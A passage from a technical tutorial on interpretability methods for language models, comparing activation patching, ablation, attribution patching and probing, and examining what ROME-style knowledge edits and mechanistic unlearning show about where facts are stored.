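ablating part i on B changes B's score by −βᵢαᵢ(B).

Neither number limits the other. In the construction Khemais uses for the proof, every part has β = 1 and contributes 1 on A and −0.5 on B. The total score on B is −1. Patching any one part raises that score to 0.5 and flips the decision, while ablating any one part raises it only to −0.5 and leaves the decision unchanged.

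Patching a region can change nothing even when ablating it ruins the output. For example, a region that keeps answers in the right format may contribute equally on inputs A and B, so patching it has no effect. This is an advantage when the question is about one concept, but it also means that a patching score of zero doesn't show that a region is unimportant.

The theorem assumes that each part writes along a fixed direction, that removing one part leaves all the others unchanged, and that the final score is linear. The self-repair described earlier violates the second assumption in real language models. Khemais tested the prediction on small transformers trained on an artificial task. Each input lists three pairs of symbols and then a query symbol, whose partner the network must find. One marker means the network should use the query symbol as written, and another means it must first undo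 a fixed scrambling of the symbols.

In one of these networks, patching identified a single site, the MLP output in the first layer, that could switch the network between the two ways of reading the query. Over 20 held-out pairs, patching this site moved the relevant score slightly past its target (median recovery 1.043) and changed the network's top answer 85% of the time. After ablation of the weights that feed the site, the network still answered 57% of the scrambled queries correctly. Nearly all the wrong answers came from reading the query literally, so the ablation had damaged the unscrambling but not the lookup.

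The two tests disagreed about this site, but less sharply than in the proof, because ablating it still ruined 43% of the answers. The result also comes from only one site in one small network. Khemais's ablations delete only a few directions, usually chosen to capture 90% of the variation between the two kinds of query, so incomplete removal could explain why some answers stayed correct.

A broader check covered 39 combinations of ablated parts in five networks. The more the ablated parts affected one another, the less well the additive model predicted the ablated network's answers (rank correlation −0.83). In one network, removing a head made the network unscramble 93% of the queries it should have read literally. Removing the same head together with the MLP in its layer caused the opposite error, and the network read 97.7% of the scrambled queries literally. An ablation result for one region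 may therefore be a poor guide to the result for a slightly larger region, although the simplified model rules out such a reversal when both removals fully meet its conditions.

### Choices that change the result

Patching scores also depend on how the tester corrupts the input. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with token replacement, which swaps the key words for similar ones of the same length, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". They tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. With token replacement the peak hardly stood out, and across window sizes it was between a fifth and a half as high as with noise.

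Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the network's normal mechanisms by giving it inputs unlike its training data, though they do not conclude that the peak under noise is an illusion. Part of their evidence comes from GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John. One head in the first layer helps by signalling that a name has appeared before. Under noise, the head largely stopped attending to the repeated name, and patching scored it as harmful to the task. Token replacement did not produce this error, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model it gave sharper results than noise.

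The choice of corruption even affects which heads patching finds. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by probability, token replacement detected one of the three name movers, neither of the two heads that signal a repeated name, and three of the four heads that steer the model away from that name. Noise detected none of the name movers, one of the repeated-name heads, and two of the heads that steer the model away. Both corruptions missed most of the name movers, which is a serious failure for a method of locating components.

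The tester must also choose how strong the noise is. Meng and colleagues report that their results hold under different noise settings, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still recover the right answer if the noise is slightly weaker. Both papers Nanda co-wrote recommend replacing tokens instead where possible, because the tester then knows what changed.

The choice of what to swap determines what the test can find. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal components that distinguish the two people, but not components that recognise political leaders or prepare to name a country, since these do the same thing in both runs. In the Mary and John task, swapping the two names' positions without changing their roles tests for the identity of the correct name, not its position. A tester who wants to know whether a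 region encodes "biology" should therefore use several kinds of contrast and avoid pairs that also swap a textbook for a blog post.

The choice of measure can matter just as much. Probability is a common one, and logit difference is another. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and the logit difference subtracts the wrong answer's score from the right one's. If the model in the Space Needle example only ever chose between two answers, this difference would be ln(p/(1 − p)), with these results:

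| Restored probability of "Seattle" | Fraction restored, by probability | Fraction restored, by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.42 |

If copying a region's activity raises the probability of the right answer from 0.001 to 0.05, the region looks irrelevant when measured by probability but important when measured by logit difference. The logit difference rises long before the model becomes likely to give the right answer. Zhang and Nanda prefer it, partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer. In a corrupted run, the answer's probability is often near zero already, so it has little room to fall.

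Larger windows make peaks more pronounced. Zhang and Nanda found stronger localisation when they restored a window of MLP layers together than when they restored each layer separately and added up the effects. The two-unit network with output max(0, a + b − 1) shows how this can happen. Restoring either unit alone has no effect, so the separate effects sum to zero, but restoring both brings back the full output. A peak from a five-layer window should therefore be credited to all five layers together, not to the middle one, and should be compared with other five-layer windows. Even that comparison can mislead. In GPT-2, the first MLP block has a large influence on every output, so windows that include it score highly whatever the task.

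A claim about location should specify the token position as well as the layer. Meng and colleagues found that MLP outputs matter most at the end of the subject's name and attention outputs matter most at the end of the prompt, so a layer could seem important or unimportant depending on which token the tester patches. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, or the tester may copy activity from a different word.

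### Patched states that never occur naturally

Patching one region leaves the rest of the network with activations from a different input, so the combination may be one that no real input produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough patches will always produce such a combination unless each neuron's natural range is independent of the other neurons' values. For example, suppose the joint activity of two neurons always lies within a circle of radius r around zero. If the tester takes the first neuron's value from a run at (r, 0) and the second's from a run at (0, r), the patched state is (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from its centre.

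Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They tested three kinds of intervention: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features), and swapping a learned subspace between runs. All three produced states that were further from natural states than natural states were from one another. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods. If the unusual part of a state doesn't affect later layers, it doesn't undermine a claim about the output.

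It does matter when the patch works through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. One of their examples is a score computed from four neurons,

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

in a network where h₁ and h₂ are always equal. The two cancel out, so the network's decision normally depends only on h₃ and h₄. One input gives the activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and a score of 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and a score of −1. Copying only h₂ from the second run into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and the score becomes exactly −1. The patch has reproduced the other input's output perfectly, with a neuron that never affects the decision in normal use.

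Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practice. Partial cancellation is common, at least between the neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues studied, but nobody knows how often it misleads patching experiments. Grant and colleagues also constructed a case without cancellation, in which a score adds up three hidden units and natural members of class A activate only the first or the second. Adding the average difference between the classes to one member of class B moves it into class A by activating only the third unit, which no natural input activates. In some contexts, the same altered state can also push the network into a third class, so a patch that looks harmless on the test prompts may not be harmless elsewhere. Patching along a single direction can create a related illusion about specificity.

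As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues change how the tester chooses the subspace to patch. They start from an existing method, distributed alignment search, which learns a transformation of the activations so that swapping one part of the transformed activations makes the network behave as if the concept had changed. They add a penalty for the distance between each patched state and the average of natural states in which every variable has the intended value. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a version of this penalty alone reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The patches were also more accurate on classes outside the training set. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the success rate of the patches.

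The penalty requires natural examples of every intended combination, and Grant and colleagues caution that smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden mechanisms. It also can't help when the claim already specifies the region, such as the forty neurons. In that case, the tester can measure how far the patched states are from natural ones, using the distance between two sets of natural states as a baseline, and repeat the patch in varied contexts. If the effect comes mainly from the most unnatural states, the patch is poor evidence about what the network normally does.

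### Fast estimates and their errors

Exact patching takes a separate run for every component, which becomes expensive in a search. Testing each of the 348,160 MLP neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the small model mentioned earlier, would take that many runs per pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which says how quickly the output measure M changes as each activation changes. If patching would change a component's activation from a to a + δ, the true effect and the estimate are

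true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate = gradient of M at a × δ

The estimate multiplies the gradient of M with respect to each activation by the change in that activation, then adds up the products if the component has several activations. This assumes that M changes linearly with the activations. If M were a² and the patch raised a from 1 to 3, the true effect would be 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so the estimate would be 2 × 2 = 4.

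Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that most of the error comes from the way the rest of the network responds to the patch. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the patched component's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger and almost unrelated to it (the correlation was 0.04), and correcting with the local value produced errors of more than 750%. They add the second-order term for the whole network,

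corrected estimate = gradient × δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. Computing the term takes one more backward pass through the network and never requires the full matrix. In the example, H is 2, so the correction adds ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 and the estimate becomes exactly 8. For large changes in activation, they divide the patch into several small steps and correct each one.

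They scored each method on the five components with the largest true effects. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
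| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction worked well on the sentences about names in most models, but in Pythia-410M the activations changed so much that a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual recall, the task for which Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, even the five-step version left errors of 32% to 64%, depending on the model. The factual prompts were altered by replacing the word at a fixed position with a random one. This may be more disruptive than swapping one landmark for another, so the errors might be smaller with better-matched prompts.

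Errors of this size can hide an important component. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those were that far off.

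A tester who has already stated a region can avoid these errors by using exact patching. Patching the forty neurons and 200 random sets of forty takes 201 runs per pair of texts in each direction, which is practical for a few hundred pairs. Adding up forty separate estimates is a poor substitute because it leaves out interactions between the neurons. In the two-unit network with output min(1, a + b), the gradient in the corrupted run gives each unit an effect of 1, for a total of 2, but restoring both raises the output by only 1. With max(0, a + b − 1), the total is 0, while the true joint effect is again 1. Attribution patching is better suited to choosing a region, which the tester can then test with exact patching on new prompts.

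## Checking that the region carries this concept and not a correlate

Suppose the forty neurons respond to Latin species names, not to biology. Because biology texts are full of such names, the neurons could still pass the probing, ablation and patching tests. To catch this, the tester has to separate biology from the things that usually accompany it.

### Swapping matched values

Two kinds of activation patching do this when used together. The tester can swap activity between inputs that share the concept's value but differ in everything else, in which case the behaviour should stay the same. The tester can also swap between inputs that differ only in the concept's value, in which case the behaviour should follow the copied value. Researchers studying the maze-solving agent described later used swaps of this kind. For the forty neurons, they would separate the two explanations like this:

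| Swap | If the neurons encode biology | If they encode Latin names |
|---|---|---|
| From a biology text with Latin names into one without | Little change | The text shifts towards Latin names |
| From a biology text without Latin names into a matched geology text | The text turns to biology | Little change |

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark on this idea. A model reads "Paris is in the continent of" while the tester copies the proposed region's activity from a sentence about Tokyo. If the region encodes the continent, the answer should change from Europe to Asia. The tester then makes the same swap while the model reads "People in Paris speak", and the answer should still be French. This gives two scores:

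Cause = share of swaps after which the target attribute takes the copied value

Isolation = share of swaps after which other attributes keep their original values

Huang and colleagues average the cause and isolation scores, which can hide a complete failure on one of them. Copying everything the model represents about Tokyo would change every attribute, scoring 1 for cause and 0 for isolation. Copying an irrelevant region would change nothing, scoring 0 for cause and 1 for isolation. Both average 0.5, so a tester should report the scores separately. In *MIB* (2025), another benchmark, copying a whole activation vector in the small model Gemma-2 2B gave the intended answers about a city's country around half the time or less at every layer. A subspace found by distributed alignment search, the learned method described earlier, did well in the middle layers.

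The choice of comparison attribute also matters. A city's country determines its continent, so an edit that moves Paris to Japan arguably should also move it to Asia. Language is a better comparison. *SAEBench* (2025), which applies the same scores to sparse autoencoders, gives the example of editing a model so that it places Paris in Japan but still answers that Parisians speak French. Sometimes no region will score well on both measures, because the model doesn't represent the two attributes separately.

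### New wordings and new tasks

A region can pass these swaps on the examples used to find it and fail on others. Huang and colleagues therefore use half of their cities to find the region, a quarter to tune the method and a quarter for testing. In another version, they split the prompt wordings the same way. For the forty neurons, the tester could find the effect with textbook passages and then test it on forum posts, exam questions and requests for a summary.

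Some internal states do carry over to new wordings. A function vector is a model's average activations with worked examples of a task in the prompt, minus its average activations without them. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks with eight wordings each in six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, vectors for producing antonyms gave 73.8% accuracy on the wording they came from and 74.4% on other wordings. For vectors that translate English into Spanish, accuracy fell from 83.3% on the original wording to 65.6% on others, mainly because a few wordings produced weak vectors.

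### Rival concepts and placebos

The tester should also put rival concepts through the same procedure. If swapping "contains Latin names" moves the output as much as swapping "is about biology", the data can't support a claim about biology in particular. The tester can also use a placebo, commonly a random direction with the same length as the real one, to show how much any change of that size would move the output.

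If an optimiser found the region, the tester should use one to find the control as well, because a direction chosen from thousands for changing the output will nearly always change it more than a random direction does. A fairer comparison is to run the same search with shuffled labels, or on a component with randomised weights.

### A stress test of attention heads

Quirke's study shows what these controls can catch. Quirke first used the ablations described earlier to find attention heads whose removal selectively harmed performance on one kind of question, then ran three more tests on selected heads.

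The kind of question could be read from the selected heads' activity, but it could be read at least as well from random heads in the same layers. The test used a simple probe that assigned each selected set's activity to the kind of question with the nearest average. The probe was right 76% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of question. Activity in one Llama head also distinguished between properties such as odd and prime with 92% accuracy.

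In Qwen, removing the five heads selected for questions about clock times lowered the log-probability of correct answers on those questions by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on any other kind of question. Quirke then restored zeroed heads at chosen tokens of the same prompt, as in the arithmetic example earlier. Restoring the leading head while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head, compared with 6% when it was restored at the answer. So far, the head looks like a good candidate for where the model represents which calculation to do.

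The last test copied the head's activity from one prompt into another. Suppose the first prompt asks for the time three hours after two o'clock and the second asks for the time three hours before. If the head carries "add", copying its activity into the second prompt should make the model favour the answer to the addition. The log-probability of that answer rose by 1.209, more than tripling its probability. But when Quirke copied activity from a question that asked for the *same* calculation as the target in a different form, the log-probability rose by 1.338. Answers that fitted neither calculation also became more likely, so the head seems to have carried over something general about the source prompt.

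Other heads that had passed the earlier tests did no better:

| Head | Damage repaired on the same prompt | Change in the copied calculation's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times, ranked 1st | 82% | +1.209 | Control rose more |
| Llama, digits, ranked 3rd | 100% | +0.001 | No effect |
| Llama, comparisons, ranked 2nd | 95% | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Llama, comparisons, ranked 3rd | 104% | −0.015 | Almost no effect |
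| Mistral, dates, ranked 1st | 102% | +0.001 | No effect |
| Mistral, comparisons, ranked 1st | 95% | +0.126 | Control had a similar effect |

Quirke lists eight heads and sets of heads that act while the model reads the prompt, and none transferred a calculation cleanly. In a separate experiment, a direction in Qwen's residual stream reliably distinguished plus from minus inside expressions such as (a + b) × c. Adding that direction to the stream never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way, so the true rate each way is below about 11% with 95% confidence.

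A transfer could also fail because the method misses a representation that is there. Quirke checked this with states already known to transfer. A function vector raised Qwen's success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task unspecified, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite. Quirke also trained three tiny transformers to add and subtract. One of them formed a compact state for the operation, and the intervention raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%. The best random direction of the same size reached 33%, so an arbitrary change of that size can switch some answers.

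These checks make the method credible in some settings, but neither involves an attention head in a large model overriding an explicit instruction. The transfer tests also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and calculation, mostly without error bars. The transfer tests are good evidence that the tested heads are not enough on their own to set the calculation. But a head might still hold part of the representation and be outweighed by the prompt's other tokens, which also state the operation.

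### How a direction can work without carrying the concept

Patching a learned direction can give misleading results that testing with new wordings doesn't reveal. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen with only two dimensions.

Suppose a component has two activations, h₁ and h₂, which are (1, 0) on input A and (−1, 0) on input B. Later layers don't use h₁, although it differs between the inputs. They would respond to a change in h₂, but it is always 0. Copying h₁ from A into B therefore changes nothing that later layers use, and copying h₂ replaces 0 with 0. Later layers can't use either activation to distinguish A from B.

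Now patch along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The rule for patching one direction is

patched B = B + (v·A − v·B)v.

Here v·A is 1/√2 and v·B is −1/√2. Their difference is √2, so the patched state is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The difference in h₁ determined the size of the change, but the diagonal direction put part of that change into h₂, giving it a value that neither input produces. If later layers respond to this value as they would to A, the diagonal appears to carry the concept. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected and h₂ dormant.

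An MLP block has room for many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the sentences about Mary and John, where the model represents which name came first. Earlier research had found that attention heads pass this information along the residual stream and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They then measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

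| What they copied | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

For the residual stream, "disconnected" means the part that the name movers can't read. Without its disconnected part, the MLP direction lost most of its effect, even though that part had no effect by itself, while the residual-stream direction lost little. The test sentences used different names, objects, places and wordings from those used to find the directions, so good performance on new examples does not rule out the illusion. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random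 numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore very weak evidence about what the trained MLP had learned.

### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They say these directions reflect how the network distributes information, and that the test for illusions also rules out good explanations.

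Their main example is a toy network from the original paper. Its hidden activations are (x, 0, x) and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Copying h₃ from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output to 5. Patching along the diagonal of h₁ and h₂ gives the state (3, 2, 1), which also outputs 5. Makelov and colleagues regard h₃ as the genuine route and the diagonal as illusory. But when Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the h₃ direction, the output rose only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the original increase.

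The same calculation leaves 40% of the effect for the *illusory* diagonal, which makes the test look even worse. But these figures hold only if the shortened direction isn't rescaled. Rescaling it to length 1, as the original code does, restores 100% of the effect for both directions. Because the network's output is a single number, both directions lie along the same line once the disconnected part is removed. The test therefore can't distinguish them in this network, as Wu and colleagues argue, but this is weak evidence about how the test performs on GPT-2, where an MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

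They also object that flipping only 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, since they routinely see far higher rates. But a patch can greatly reduce a model's preference for an answer without changing the answer. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the model's preference for that name over the wrong one has halved, but its answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that partial effects matter because several components often contribute to one answer, and three such patches together could flip it.

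Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is harder to rebut. Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so each direction may do no more than produce one particular answer.

The two groups agree on where the name-order information is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, intervening on a direction in the residual stream flipped about 70% of answers, while intervening on one in the MLP flipped about 4%. They also found that no single attention head in that layer could carry the information. The concept therefore lies along one direction of the residual stream, which many heads write to together.

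A successful patch along a learned direction is weak evidence that the surrounding component normally uses that direction, so the tester should also copy the whole component. If that doesn't change the output, either the patch works through a dormant route or the component contains two signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is less likely but don't rule it out. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which everything passing between layers at a given token must go through. Grant and colleagues point out that natural inputs do not vary along a dormant direction, so the earlier check of distance from natural states can help detect the illusion. Copying all forty neurons avoids the diagonal problem because a neuron that is 0 on both inputs stays at 0, but the cancelling neurons described earlier could still give a misleading result.

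### When steering works but reading fails

If the forty neurons control behaviour, it is natural to expect a probe to find the relevant information in them. Nadaf's function vectors suggest that this can fail. For each of the 72 combinations of task and model, Nadaf measured how often the vector produced the right answer. Nadaf also applied the model's final output step to its intermediate layers *without* the vector, a technique called the logit lens, and checked whether the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. With a threshold of 10% for both measures, the results were:

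| | Answer readable | Answer not readable |
|---|---|---|
| Steering works | 58 | 10 |
| Steering fails | 3 | 1 |

One of the ten cases was naming capital cities in Llama-3.1-8B. Nadaf reports that steering reached 88% accuracy (the average across wordings was 66.5%), but the logit lens found the answer at most 5.6% of the time. A more flexible, nonlinear probe recovered the answers in five of the ten cases, including this one (39.6%), so in those five the information was present in a form the logit lens couldn't decode.

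On a task about the colours of objects, the probe included the right colour among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time. A control probe trained on shuffled labels did as well or better, because there are only a few common colours to guess. Without this control, Nadaf would have counted the first probe's results as successes.

Every decoder failed in the other five cases, but this is weaker evidence for a separation between control and readability than it seems. A function vector probably carries an instruction such as "name the capital", while the decoders looked for an answer such as "Paris". Nadaf makes a similar distinction and finds that even very effective vectors give mostly nonsense when read as words, but did not test whether a probe could identify the *task* from the same activations. The experiment therefore shows that a state can control an answer that the decoders could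 not read from the unsteered model, but not that a concept can control behaviour while itself being unreadable. Testing that would require probing for the same variable that the intervention changes.

Reading the intermediate layers is also an unreliable way to check whether an intervention has worked. On the colour task, steering Mistral's instruction-tuned model raised the share of cases in which the logit lens found the right answer from 1.2% to 91.8%. But when Nadaf successfully steered the base Llama model to name a word's first letter, the logit lens found the answer at most 3.5% of the time.

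## What successful edits show about location

Experiments have cast doubt on two inferences that researchers have relied on. The first is that if a fact is stored in layer 6, then layer 6 should be the best place to change it. The second is that if changing layer 6 changes the fact, then layer 6 stored it.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME (short for rank-one model editing) is the method that Meng and colleagues introduced alongside causal tracing. It changes one fact by altering one weight matrix. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describe the idea behind it, which is to treat the second matrix of an MLP block, W, as a memory that links keys to values. The key k is the block's internal activity at the last token of the subject's name. The value v = Wk is what the block then writes to the residual stream. To make the model say that Lionel Messi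 plays for Inter Miami instead of Barcelona, the editor takes two steps:

1. Find a new value v\*. With the weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts the block's output at the last token of "Lionel Messi" until the model answers "Inter Miami".
2. Change W so that Messi's key produces v\*.

The simplest change that achieves the second step is

Δ = (v\* − v)kᵀ / (k·k),

because (W + Δ)k = v + (v\* − v) = v\*. A matrix made from one column times one row has rank one, hence the name. For another key k′, the output changes by (v\* − v)(k·k′)/(k·k), so a subject whose key is perpendicular to Messi's is unaffected, while one with an overlap of 0.6 receives 60% of the change. ROME reduces this interference by using statistics about how keys vary across a large body of text. A later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several adjacent layers and can edit many facts at once.

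This calculation works whether or not W stored the old fact. The equation in the second step has a solution in every layer, as long as the key isn't zero. Whether the model's answer changes depends on whether gradient descent can find a v\* that the later layers turn into "Inter Miami".

Meng and colleagues chose the layer from their causal tracing results, averaged over many facts. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, the default was layer 6.

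### Whether tracing predicts where edits work

Hase and colleagues tested this choice fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, and for many of them the effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually make their edits. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at layer 6 and at eight other layers spread through the network. Their main measure was

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

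where p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises p from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or 0.99.

If an edit works best where the fact is stored, facts with a strong trace at layer 6 should be easier to edit there. Instead the correlation was −0.13, a weak relationship in the wrong direction. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could explain:

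| Information used to predict the score | R² (share of variation explained) |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 0.947 |
| The tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

The 0.947 is less impressive than it looks because almost all of it comes from the difference between the last layer and the others. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other tested layer, which leaves little variation to explain among them. The prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report imply an average score near zero in the last layer.

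Measures that leave more variation for tracing to explain are a better test. When Hase and colleagues scored the edits on paraphrases of the prompt, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but adding it raised the total only to 30.3%. Their conclusion therefore still stands, but the paraphrase result supports it better than the headline figures do.

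### Five editing problems

Tracing measures how strongly activity supports the *true* answer, so inserting a false answer might be the wrong task to compare it with. Hase and colleagues therefore devised four variants of the editing task. In their example, the prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" and the true answer is "Spain". They tried each variant with ROME, MEMIT, and ordinary fine-tuning of either one layer or five adjacent layers. The last column of the table gives the most that tracing added to R² for any of these four methods.

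| Problem | Aim of the edit | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Restore the answer the model gives when noise obscures the subject | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when noise obscures the subject | 0.032 |

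Fact Forcing matches the conditions of causal tracing most closely, and it is the only problem where tracing helped noticeably. The gain was noticeable only with fine-tuning (0.027 for one layer and 0.032 for five); with ROME it was 0.003. Always editing an early or middle layer would still work better for Fact Forcing than using tracing to choose the layer.

The results were similar in GPT-2 XL, on a second set of questions, with wider tracing windows and with a localisation method that zeroes activations instead of restoring them. They were also similar for the 74 facts whose trace was concentrated in a few layers, where adding the tracing effect raised R² only from 0.927 to 0.929. This check addresses the objection that facts are so spread out that an edit at any layer changes part of them.

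Hase and colleagues caution that they studied only short English prompts about simple facts, in models no larger than 6 billion parameters. They still see some value in tracing, because it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where activity carries information about a fact during a run, while an edit shows where an intervention can change the answer. The two places can differ because an edit in one layer may override information that the model gathers in others. Suppose layers 12 to 16 together add 5 points to the score for "Spain". An edit in layer 6 could add 9 points to the score for "Sweden" and make it the answer, even if the later layers still added their 5 points to "Spain". The edit could also change the representation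 of the university so that the later layers retrieve "Sweden" instead.

Hase and colleagues find it puzzling that an edit can succeed at a layer other than the one where the fact seems to be stored. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream. ROME's first step may partly explain the result. It optimises a new value for the chosen layer instead of moving a stored value from another layer, so the new value can take a form that the following layers can use. Hase and colleagues left the hypothesis that such edits override the stored fact for others to test.

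### Choosing layers in newer models

According to *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), follow-up work on more models also found that the choice of layer predicts success better than tracing does. Many researchers still choose layers by tracing. *Moir* (2026) traces six models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and in each one edits the seven adjacent layers with the largest total effect. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses tracing to select layers 3 to 10 in Gemma-2-2B, but also compares eight candidate groups of layers by making the same 1,000 edits in each. That comparison is a more direct basis for choosing layers because it measures how well the edits work.

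Tracing can still help a tester avoid a bad layer. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing the layers chosen by tracing in Gemma 3 worked slightly better on most measures than editing the last three layers. The success rate rose from 94.77% to 95.22%, and the score on a finer-grained test of generalisation rose from 70.90 to 75.01. But the last layers are a weak alternative to compare against, and GPT-J's last layer was also by far the worst place for ROME edits.

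Park and Jo compared ordinary language models with masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. In both kinds, tracing and direct tests of editing pointed to early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing edits directly.

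Park and Jo's experiment also shows why a *failed* edit is weak evidence against a location. Their edits in the diffusion models worked for one-token answers but got much worse as answers got longer. They had optimised each edit with the whole answer blank, but when the model writes a long answer, it passes through states where part of the answer is already filled in. Including those states in the optimisation recovered much of the lost performance, so the problem was how they had computed the edit rather than the location.

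### When location makes an edit more robust

Hase and colleagues mostly tested whether the model gives the new answer. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether the old answer could still be recovered in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, and found that the location of the edit can matter a great deal.

Guo and colleagues separate two stages of recalling a fact. In the lookup stage, MLP layers add information about a subject to its representation, such as the sport an athlete plays. In the extraction stage, later components turn this information into an answer. Guo and colleagues argue that causal tracing and similar methods tend to identify extraction components, because they score components by their effect on the output. An edit to the extraction stage may leave the fact in the model, where a different question can retrieve it.

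Researchers trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer and chose the layers where probe accuracy rose fastest as the lookup layers. For more varied facts, they used path patching to find MLP layers that affect the answer through the extraction components. They then fine-tuned only the chosen components of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes. The controls included fine-tuning random components with the same number of parameters, random MLP layers, and the whole model.

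The researchers trained all the edits on sentence-completion prompts. When they switched to multiple-choice questions, edits to the lookup layers produced the new answer over 40% more often than edits anywhere else. They also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten sports after edits at traced locations, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. After edits at traced locations, probes could still detect the original sport in the early layers with almost 100% accuracy.

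This is good evidence that the lookup layers are a better place to edit these facts, because the controls include random regions and the tests go beyond the prompts used in training. However, Guo and colleagues tuned the training settings on only three representative choices of location, so some of the controls may have had worse settings. The relearning comparison was also informative for only one task, because in the others the model relearned the facts too easily or hardly at all, regardless of where the edit was made.

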